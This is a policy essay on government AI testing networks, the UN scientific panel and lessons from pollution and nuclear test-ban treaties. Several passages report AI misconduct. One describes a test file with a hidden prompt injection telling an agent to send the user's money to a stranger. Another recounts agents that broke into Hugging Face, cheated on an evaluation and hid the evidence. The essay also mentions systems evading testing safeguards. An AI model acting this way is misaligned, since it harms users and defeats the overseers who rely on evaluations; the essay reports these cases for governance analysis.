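Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and that Britain became its coordinator. Governments that disagree about regulation can discuss measurement more easily than safety, but members still have interests to protect. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American testing centre, said the centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

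In the network's second joint test, Singapore's institute gave about 700 prompts to two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that members translated the prompts from English into nine other languages and checked whether the models would help with crimes or leak private information, and whether they could be jailbroken. The safeguards generally worked slightly less well in the other languages, but the results were within about 10–15% of those in English.

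The third test covered AI agents, and the members mainly wanted to learn how to test them. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the tasks in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In one, a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Across nine languages, the larger of two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are rough because some failures were technical and the testers ran each task only once per language.

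Canada's work in Farsi shows why local testers are useful. The smaller model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers read the records and concluded that the model often tried to follow harmful instructions but failed because it handled Farsi badly. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A developer that tested only in English would miss this, and a government that looked only at the scores would be falsely reassured.

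The testers also tried using other models to mark the results. Their marks differed from those of human markers on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. The differences were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya therefore cannot rely on automatic marking in Kiswahili, one of its national languages, and needs trained markers who speak it.

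Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part of the exercise on two downloadable models. They found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which ruined four out of ten attempts. A country running its first tests alone might have mistaken such failures for evidence that the models were harmless.

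For downloadable models, this work produces the most independent grade of knowledge, because governments chose the questions and did the testing with their own people. Kenya, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks. But neither report describes early access to an unreleased model, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, took part in neither exercise. The network has given its members practice in testing, but not access to the models that would matter most to a treaty.

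### A manual for beginners

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), tells outside evaluators who run automatically marked tests to define what they want to measure, choose a suitable public test, adjust the set-up until the model performs as well as it can, and compare a sample of the automatic marks with human ones.

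That would help a new institute check a developer's published score, which is the middle grade of independence. But the guide doesn't cover how to design a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and trials that measure how much a model helps a person with a task. A testing threshold for biological or hacking risks would probably depend on such evidence. The members plan to work on agents next.

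Even with better guidance, some countries will be unable to run certain tests on their own. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive material, such as biological and hacking questions and details of jailbreaks. This is sensible, but it means that a country without access to that material could not repeat the tests that matter most to a treaty. The network could let visiting officials run those tests on its members' premises and check the results without taking the questions home.

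### Help from an ally

A government can learn about models it has never tested if a better-equipped ally shares its findings. British and Australian ministers signed a memorandum in Canberra in May 2026. The two countries' institutes will share information on frontier capabilities, do joint research and may exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. That autumn, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that began in 2024. According to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they will regularly exchange information on capabilities and test methods, and explore coordinated evaluations. They can send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

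How independent this makes Canada or Australia depends on what Britain shares. If Britain shares only its conclusions, they have to trust another government, although AISI has less reason than a developer to play down a danger. Their own staff could check those conclusions if Britain also shared the test records. An Australian scientist who spent a year designing tests at AISI would also bring that skill home. But neither announcement promises the partner country access to a model.

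Britain's allies also depend on its relations with Washington. During the access dispute that September, Australia and Canada stood to lose any findings AISI would have shared from testing the withheld models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister for the restored access. A small country with no testing record would have had much less influence.

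Even the EU has had little control over its access to Anthropic's Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost it within days, when the American government restricted foreign use. Washington later lifted the restrictions, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could bring them back, according to DW. A treaty could give every member's testers a right of access that the developer's home government could not suspend on its own.

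### Assessments for everyone

Governments that cannot test models can still read independent scientists' assessments of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain provides its secretariat. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent specialists who write the report have the final say. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Its advisers included nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as well as the United States and China. Two short updates came out in late 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026.

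In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and must produce one summary report a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) says the panel's reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the danger a model poses but should not tell governments what limit to set.

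UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, according to the Inquirer. They serve for three years. The Trump administration objected to the "nontransparent way" they were chosen and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

Governments have less control over this panel than over the UN's climate panel, whose member states help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and guiding the work, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Keeping governments out protects the findings from political editing, but a government may find it easier to ignore a report it had no part in. Company influence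 is a separate concern, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

The climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. It covered seven subjects, from security to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

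On 21 September the panel published a brief on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief explains that such behaviour may get worse as models improve, because more competent models, though they make fewer ordinary mistakes, are more effective at pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's conclusion that the agents had adopted such a goal, which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

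An explanation like this is useful to a foreign ministry with no AI specialists because it connects one incident to the question of whether future models will be harder to control. But the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and most of the facts about the attack came from OpenAI's systems. The panel's members can compare sources and notice weak arguments, so reading the brief is better than reading only OpenAI's account. That still falls short of the middle grade unless someone has checked the underlying records.

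The panel's members also disagree with one another. On the day it published the brief, Bengio said scientists should separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still differ. Joelle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Governments hoping the panel will settle whether extreme risks justify a treaty will probably have to wait.

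*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the panel with the network of government institutes. The institutes could then supply measurements the panel can't make itself, and all UN members could see the results. This seems the most promising way to extend the network's work beyond its ten members, provided the institutes can publish enough for the panel to judge their methods.

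### Money for poorer states

The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The request does not specify an amount of money, a donor or a date. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Kenya and South Africa among the supporters.

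In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and computing power for AI. That figure was a target, and donors may not meet it. The fund would support AI use generally, and testing would need only a small part of it. The American testing centre ran on about $15 million in 2026, or 0.5% of the target, so several African countries could share a centre of that size without using much of the fund.

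Kenya has already received some help in kind through the network. Singapore ran the joint tests, wrote instructions for the people marking them and put its testing software online for anyone to use. This help is enough for Kenya to start testing downloadable models. With funding, Kenya could hire more testers and reach the strongest grade on those models. It would still need the developer's permission, and perhaps the US government's, to test an unreleased American model.

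### China's institutes

China is not a member of the network, so its researchers have built separate bodies. In February 2025 a group of universities and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Prominent participants include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published its own tests of leading models for risks including hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that some models had reached its early-warning levels but none had crossed its "red lines". Those models are now well out of date, but the tests show that Chinese state-backed researchers can also choose their own questions and methods.

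Chinese and Western specialists work together on reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, which is a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. Zeng was China's nominee on the advisory panel for the first full International AI Safety Report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge. The contributors included people from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, a Chinese government research academy, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI.

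The study recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. Western advocates of limits want much the same. The study defines frontier AI by what a system can do and sets no fixed level of training computation. According to the study, specialists do not yet understand well enough what could trigger loss of control and other catastrophic risks. It leaves out military uses and states that it does not represent any country's position.

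Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also examined how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to August 2026. Most did fairly well at setting up institutions but worse at testing and verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study recommends coordinating model evaluations so that results are comparable across countries.

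Writing a report together is much easier than testing a model together, because nobody has to hand over a model or reveal a dangerous question. But a joint test would be more valuable to countries such as Kenya. If Chinese and British testers ran the same test on the same downloadable model and got the same result, other governments would have good reason to believe it, since neither side would gain by covering for the other. No developer would have to share secrets, because the model would already be available to download.

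### Has any government changed its position?

There is no known case of shared expertise leading a government to accept a binding limit on frontier AI. The nearest candidate is the September call led by Finland and Norway. It asks for compulsory testing before release and for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, so such evidence clearly influenced the wording.

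But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so the leaders did not need a UN panel to tell them about it. The panel's brief is also unlikely to have prompted their call, since both came out on the same day. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

Membership of the testing network does not explain who signed either. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed, but those of Britain, France and the United States, also members, were not on the list at the launch. Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa signed without belonging to the network. Britain was not among the first signatories even though it has the network's most experienced testers and its prime minister wants to act as an "honest broker" on global standards during its G20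 presidency.

It is too early to conclude that shared expertise has no effect. The network is two years old, the UN panel first met in March 2026, and no state has yet had to decide whether to accept a binding international limit on frontier AI. Pollution treaties have a much longer record, which includes states that received technical help before deciding whether to accept a binding target.

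## Did technical help bring reluctant states into pollution treaties?

Algeria, China and Britain each resisted an international pollution agreement and later dropped their opposition. In all three cases, scientists had produced new evidence in the meantime, sometimes with outside money or foreign partners. But the terms on offer and the political pressure on each government had often changed too, so it is hard to say how much the evidence contributed to the change of position.

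### Algeria and the Mediterranean

In the early 1970s, cities and factories around the Mediterranean discharged much of their waste untreated into the sea. Poorer countries feared that pollution controls would hold back their new industries. Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, said he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought together the coastal states, which adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975. UNEP paid for equipment and training so that laboratories in the poorer countries could help measure the pollution. Without this help, Algeria would have had to rely mostly on scientists from France and other richer countries, which had their own interests in the outcome.

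Haas developed his theory of epistemic communities partly from this case. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), he argues that the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then steered their governments towards new objectives. Scientists gained influence inside ministries, where they could argue that pollution threatened Algeria's own coast. Algeria dropped its opposition before the coastal states signed a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. It became a party in 1983, the year the protocol took effect.

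The training came before the change of policy, as Haas's account would predict. But Gabriela Kütting, who criticises the way scholars judge such agreements, points out that the protocol listed substances for states to control without setting emission limits or deadlines. Algeria had therefore not accepted a binding target. Frantzi's *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?* finds that the Barcelona Convention, the legal framework for the plan, was successful when states created it but that its later performance was inadequate.

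The main weakness in Haas's causal claim is that governments may have begun to take pollution seriously first, and then promoted the experts because they needed scientists. Algeria was also getting equipment, training and a voice in a regional body in return for a promise that required very little of it. According to Kütting, the protocol's list of substances drew on European Community law and on rules for the north-east Atlantic, so the Mediterranean scientists may have influenced states' decisions to sign more than the protocol's content.

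Dunlop (2011) suggests more generally, in *Epistemic Communities*, that Haas's emphasis on agreed knowledge may overstate what experts can achieve alone, because they also have to bargain with interest groups and rival scientists. The Mediterranean states' later talks on offshore oil and gas fit this criticism. These states had already cooperated on science for years, but the oil industry was heavily involved and the talks took nearly ten years. Only nine members signed the resulting protocol in 1994, and Kütting found that it still set no clear standards.

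Experts did produce more specific goals. In 1985 the Mediterranean governments adopted ten priority targets for reducing pollution over the next decade. Policymakers often quoted these targets, but the governments never wrote them into the plan's legal agreements.

### Why China and India rejected the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required much more of its members. Richer countries had to halve their use of ozone-destroying CFCs. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years, up to 0.3 kilograms per person a year, before making the same cut. Even with this grace period, China and India refused to sign.

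Both had invested heavily in factories that made or used CFCs. Talbot reports in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that one CFC refrigerant cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while a substitute was expected to cost $3 a pound in 1994. New equipment would add to the cost. The two governments also thought it unfair to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. The original treaty required richer countries to help with aid or credit for new technology, but it did not create a fund or specify an amount.

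More than a year before the ozone treaty opened for signature, Chinese scientists had persuaded their leaders that the ozone layer needed protection, but China still stayed out. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe how Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone depletion and China's possible contribution to it in 1984. The work attracted national attention and prompted Song Jian, the head of the state science commission, to send observers to a UN meeting in Rome in May 1986, which began China's involvement in the negotiations.

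China's ministries disagreed about the cost of joining the treaty. The chemical industry ministry worried that imported substitutes would put new Chinese factories out of business, and the planning commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to switch. The ministry responsible for refrigerator makers wanted to join, because the treaty barred members from trading in CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. If China stayed out, its refrigerator makers would lose their export markets in member countries.

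In 1987 China's cabinet, the State Council, asked the environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing the treaty. The ministries concentrated on trade, and some officials also felt that China had an international duty to act. They agreed that China should not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. The study therefore helped a divided government work out what it wanted, as Haas's theory would predict, but the government chose to hold out for payment.

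China and India then joined the negotiations and demanded an international fund. Cost estimates for the two countries helped show how large the problem was. *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (Tieszen 2010) gives early figures of $1.4 billion for China and $1.964 billion for India. A government hoping for compensation has an interest in a high estimate, so donors had good reason to want one they could check.

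### What the London amendments offered

In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory planned to spend $10 million on new equipment and a version that avoided CFCs would cost $12 million, the Fund would pay the extra $2 million. Developed and developing countries would have an equal say in running the Fund, with seven members each on the committee that approved its spending.

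Donors promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Even the larger sum was only about 7% of the two countries' combined cost estimates, and other countries needed help too. But the switch would take much longer than three years, and China and India could expect further payments. China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991, and India joined in June 1992.

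The timing helps separate the effect of the money from the effects of the other terms. The grace period and the trade restrictions were already in the 1987 text and had not been enough to bring in either country, whereas the Fund was new. Zhao and Ortolano, who interviewed Chinese officials, call the Fund the "dominant incentive".

The trade restrictions probably still mattered. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and a ban on products containing them was due to follow, so the pressure to join was growing while the two countries negotiated. China was also vulnerable because it imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank, explains that without trade sanctions, countries outside the treaty would have had a reason to expand production as members cut theirs.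 The sanctions made staying out less attractive, and the Fund helped cover the cost of joining. Nobody can say whether China would have joined for the same money without the threat of sanctions.

The grace period reduced the cost further by letting developing countries keep meeting basic needs while they watched richer ones try out substitutes. After London, developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, about ten years longer than developed ones.

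Scientists also reported new findings between the two meetings. Talbot describes a 1988 assessment which found that the ozone layer had thinned by 1.7–3% between 1969 and 1986 over latitudes that include much of China, the United States and Europe. Such findings led the members to replace the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out. The phase-out made the treaty more valuable to China but also more expensive, so the findings may have strengthened China's case for payment as much as its wish to join.

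The cost studies gave donors a specific sum to discuss in response to a complaint about fairness, though they could not make substitutes cheaper. According to Tieszen, China had received $851 million from the Fund by July 2009, a third of all the money the Fund had paid out. That is about 60% of the original estimate for China, but the comparison is rough because the treaty came to cover more chemicals and prices rose.

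### What the help did after China joined

Signing did not mean that China could do what it had promised. In 1996, its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above the target it had set itself, and its consumption was 65% above target. The economy was growing fast, but Zhao and Ortolano also blame weak administration.

The office in charge of the programme had little experience of managing projects, and companies did not know how to apply for money. The environment agency kept local environmental bureaus out, and some of the bureaus believed this was partly to keep control of the funds. The bureaus normally enforced the agency's rules, so without them the agency had to rely on figures from industrial ministries. The ministries had a reason to overstate their factories' use of the chemicals, because higher use could bring more money. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received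 nothing from the Fund, and many had never heard of it or of the requirement to cut CFCs.

Technical assistance was much more useful at this stage. The Fund paid for training courses and, with UNEP's help, set up a data management centre in China. The programme's director said that training for central officials, local bureaus and customs officers had been essential. By 1999 the office had more than 40 staff, half of them temporary, in an agency of only about 200 people.

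In 1997 China also began using local bureaus to collect data and inspect factories, so the agency could compare their figures with the ministries'. In 1998 China began to receive money for whole industries, starting with halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It received each year's payment only if it had met that year's target. This gave officials a continuing reason to comply, whereas a single payment for signing would have given them no further reason once they had spent it.

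By the end of 1999 China had frozen its production and consumption of the main CFCs and halons, as the treaty required. This was easier than it sounds, because the treaty set the limit at China's average level for 1995–97, when the country was using much more than it had planned. The limit was still binding, though, and China met the halon part more than two years early.

Donors were less reliable than the treaty implied. In December 1994 the Fund was almost $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Some specialists thought richer countries had slowed their payments once developing countries had joined. Chinese officials worried the money would run out, which was one reason they wanted to finish the work early. A state that accepts a limit in return for future payments needs some protection, such as a right to suspend its obligations if the money stops.

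### Britain and acid rain

Britain was reluctant for a different reason. Winds carried sulphur from its coal-fired power stations to Norway and Sweden, where lakes were losing their fish. Britain would have paid for the controls while other countries received much of the benefit. In 1985 many European governments signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions to 30% below their 1980 level by 1993. Britain refused, citing the expense and doubts about how much the cuts would help.

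In 1980 Norway published the results of an eight-year research programme. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned body that ran power stations in England and Wales, responded with its own research. Each side had reasons to distrust the other's findings, since Norway wanted Britain to cut its emissions and the board would have to pay for the cuts.

To get round this, the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, offered in spring 1983 to pay for an independent investigation by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He expected critics to distrust the board's own work however good it was, according to *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991), an account by Sir John Mason, the Society's treasurer at the time. The sponsor could help settle the objectives, scope and scale at the start, but the Society would have full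 control after that.

The Norwegian and Swedish academies joined the five-year programme, and Britain's National Coal Board shared the cost, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986). The industries suspected of causing the pollution were therefore paying scientists from the countries that accused them. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, gave money to the states whose behaviour it was meant to change.

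One part of the programme examined mud from lake beds. The remains of tiny algae build up there in layers, and because different species tolerate different levels of acidity, scientists can use them to work out when a lake became acid. *Royal Society Water Acidification Project (SWAP) Palaeolimnology Programme* describes a plan to trace this history at important sites and test competing explanations for the acidification in all three countries. For example, conifers planted around a lake might have made it acid, but they could not have started the process if the lake had turned acid before the planting.

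The people running the programme also had access to the prime minister. Nicholson (1984), the government's chief scientific adviser, listed Margaret Thatcher, Mason, Marshall and the head of the electricity board's research laboratories among those attending a discussion of acid rain in May 1984. Both independent scientists and the industry could put their case directly to the government.

### The decision to fit scrubbers

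In September 1986 the British government announced that the electricity board would fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, at three large coal-fired power stations. The plan would cost about £600 million and was expected to cut Britain's sulphur emissions by 14%. That was less than half the cut required by the protocol Britain had refused to sign, and the decision did not bind Britain to any international target.

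The joint research programme's final findings cannot explain the 1986 decision, because the programme had not finished by then. Ministers were discussing its "recently completed" results in March 1990, according to Hansard's *Surface Water Acidification*. Early results might have influenced the decision, however. Marshall had supported the research and ran the organisation that would fit the scrubbers, so he was well placed to act on them.

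Diplomacy is another plausible explanation. Thatcher visited Norway in the same month as the announcement, and acid rain was a serious grievance there. The European Commission had been pressing since 1983 for large cuts in power station emissions across the European Community. West Germany, once an opponent of strict controls, now supported them, which left Britain more isolated.

The government's forecast fits the diplomatic explanation quite well. Asked about Scandinavian lakes, the environment minister William Waldegrave said that the scrubbers should reduce sulphur deposition by about 1–2% by 1997 (Hansard, 1986). If ministers had acted mainly because new research showed how to save those lakes, they would probably have chosen a larger cut. But a government can accept that its pollution does harm and still pay for only a small part of the remedy.

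The joint research programme was still unfinished when Britain accepted a binding target in 1988, under a European Community directive on large power stations. The directive required Britain to cut these stations' sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% from the 1980 level by 2003. The Commission had first proposed that cut for the Community as a whole by 1995, so Britain gained eight years by bargaining. In 1994 Britain also signed a new European sulphur protocol, which set national targets based partly on a computer model of how much pollution ecosystems could tolerate.

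By then complying was becoming cheaper. After the government privatised the electricity industry, companies built gas-fired stations, which emit almost no sulphur, for reasons that had little to do with acid rain. IEMA's *uk waters recovering from acid rain* (2005) reports that British sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by 84% since 1970. Researchers found signs of recovery among native algae and invertebrates at about half of the 22 sensitive lakes and streams they had monitored since 1988. They credited both emission controls and the switch to gas. Cheap gas may have contributed as much as better science to Britain's later willingness to accept strict limits.

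### What expertise did alone

Technical help had the least competition from other explanations in Algeria's case, and Algeria accepted the weakest commitment.

| State | New expertise | Payment or pressure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | UN-funded laboratories and training | Little, apart from the help itself | 1980 protocol without limits or deadlines |
| China | Its own ozone research and cost-benefit study | Multilateral Fund, trade restrictions, grace period | Binding phase-out of CFCs and halons |
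| Britain | Joint research with Norway and Sweden | Pressure from Scandinavia and the European Community | Scrubbers in 1986, binding target in 1988 |

The pattern in these three cases fits Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. When a treaty requires expensive changes, a government with better information may accept that the danger is real and still be unwilling to pay for the changes.

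Expertise still made agreements easier to reach or keep in ways that money could not, even where it did not decide whether a state would join. Chinese scientists got their government to take part in the ozone talks before anyone offered it a fund. The cost studies gave negotiators something more precise to argue about, and training later helped China spend the money properly. In the acid rain dispute, the joint programme produced findings that neither side could easily dismiss as the other's propaganda.

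A similar fund for frontier AI would be harder to design. An engineer can estimate the extra cost of making a refrigerator without CFCs, because the factory will still produce refrigerators. A developer that gives up a larger training run loses a model nobody has built, whose revenue and military value are hard to estimate. A fund could more easily pay for monitoring equipment, inspections and testing staff. That might be enough to bring in a country with no frontier developers, but it would do little to compensate the United States or China for giving up a lead.

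The acid rain programme would be easier to copy. Developers could pay for a joint study by scientists from rival countries and have no control over the results. However, Marshall's arrangement gave sponsors a say in the original scope. That could be a serious weakness for AI, because a developer could keep the most important model out of an independent study and still accept all of its findings.

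### The problem with famous successes

Scholars know of these cases partly because the states changed position. Suppose outside bodies gave technical help to 40 reluctant states and four then accepted a binding target. If researchers wrote mainly about those four, readers would think the help worked well, even though the other 36 had not changed position. Some of the four might also have accepted the target without help.

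The academic literature does little to correct this. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's 1992 essay, but few identified a group of experts by the four kinds of shared belief he set out. Many used "epistemic community" loosely for any experts who advise a government. Researchers have not agreed on which groups to count, so a success rate is hard to work out.

Other cases are less encouraging. Dunlop's research covers growth hormones for livestock. Experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and governments used their advice to justify opposite policies. In South Africa, a rival group of experts offered a fundamentally different account of AIDS and called for very different treatment policies. The United States had some of the world's leading climate scientists but still stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Its huge acid rain research programme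 also failed to give Congress the results in time.

Comparing decisions by the same state avoids part of this problem, because much about the country stays the same. One example is China's handling of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The ozone treaty's members agreed to control it in 1992. China's environment agency wanted to ratify the change, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco bureau worried about farmers, who had no substitute that worked as well across different crops and pests.

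UNEP helped China write a strategy for controlling methyl bromide, and the Multilateral Fund paid for two training and research projects. China wanted to test alternatives to the chemical in its own soils and climate before deciding. But it could not get more money for demonstration projects until it ratified, so it would have had to accept the obligations before finding out whether it could meet them. Delay made the decision harder, because the treaty required developing countries to freeze their use of methyl bromide in 2002 and cut it by 20% in 2005.

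China accepted the phase-out of CFCs within a year of the London meeting, but it did not join the 1992 amendment, which covered methyl bromide, until 2003. The government had scientific advice and some technical help in both cases. For CFCs, it also had substitutes that its factories could use and a fund that would pay for the switch, but it was still waiting for both for methyl bromide.

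## Technical work before a treaty: the nuclear test ban

In 1976, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a worldwide system to detect nuclear explosions. They worked on it for almost 18 years before governments began negotiating the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which adopted much of their design. Several writers now want similar work on how to check compliance with limits on frontier AI. But the test ban treaty has still not come into force, which makes it a less encouraging precedent.

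### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the air or the sea spreads radioactive debris and makes sound waves that distant instruments can detect. If the bomb explodes deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris, and the main evidence at a distance is seismic waves (vibrations travelling through the earth). Earthquakes also make these waves many times a day. A government considering a ban therefore had to know the smallest explosion it could tell apart from an earthquake, because a rival might test anything smaller without being detected.

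An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so every seismic station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Checking the first movement works well for large events, but background vibration can hide it in small ones. Seismologists later found other clues, including that earthquakes usually send stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions that look equally large by other measures.

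Inspectors could visit the site of a seismic event that might have been a nuclear test, but the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as likely spies. Better seismology would mean fewer doubtful events and fewer visits, so the prospects for a treaty depended partly on the instruments.

### The Geneva experts

The United States carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, called Rainier, in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of conventional explosive. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no one had detected it more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) points out that this recording contained numerous signals of similar strength within 24 hours, so it was poor evidence for the new figure.

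Experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva in July 1958. Their evidence on underground explosions came almost entirely from Rainier, an American test in 1957. They proposed about 180 control posts around the world, mostly on land. They expected this network to recognize 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more as earthquakes. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

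The estimate lasted only a few months. In early January 1959, the United States released results from several more underground nuclear tests it had carried out the previous October. The explosions had shaken the ground less than the Geneva experts assumed, and the first movement was harder to read. American scientists now thought the network would reach the promised standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Soviet negotiators, who considered the Geneva findings settled, objected to reopening them. American theorists soon raised another concern, decoupling, in which a country muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

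It was better to learn this before signing a treaty than afterwards, but the experts may have been too pessimistic. Nobody built the 1958 network, but Console reports that, judging by later networks, it could probably have monitored the whole world down to magnitude 3 instead of magnitude 4, a tenfold difference in ground movement.

By early 1963, the two governments were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, since both countries later exploded bombs of four megatons or more underground.

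### Paying for a science

After the 1959 setback, an American panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner called for a large research programme in seismology. President Eisenhower approved one, Vela Uniform, and gave it to the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA. The programme had cost about $450 million by 1970, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna). In *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (2024), the State Department seismologist Jih credits ARPA and other defence bodies with developing the technical basis for every American test-ban negotiation that followed.

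Vela paid for 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. These greatly helped earthquake research, but single stations were not sensitive enough to detect small tests. The programme therefore also built arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose recordings a computer adds together. A real signal crosses an array in a regular pattern, while the background noise is mostly unrelated from one instrument to the next. Adding the recordings with the right time delays strengthens the signal, and the delays show which direction it came from. The largest array, in Montana, had 525 sensors spread over 200 km.

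Norway's geology was good for recording Soviet tests, so in 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large array there. The agreement allowed both countries to share the data openly. Norway set up a research group, NORSAR, to run the array, and the group soon made discoveries of its own. In an experiment that began in 1979, NORSAR used six sensors within about 2 km of one another to locate nearby earthquakes and explosions. For most events, the locations were about as accurate as those from the entire Nordic network. A 25-sensor version opened in 1985 and became the model for stations in other countries.

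Norway had no nuclear weapons, but with American money it acquired experts who could judge the evidence for themselves. It still depended on ARPA for the large array, which ARPA had cut from 22 groups of sensors to seven when it changed its priorities in 1976.

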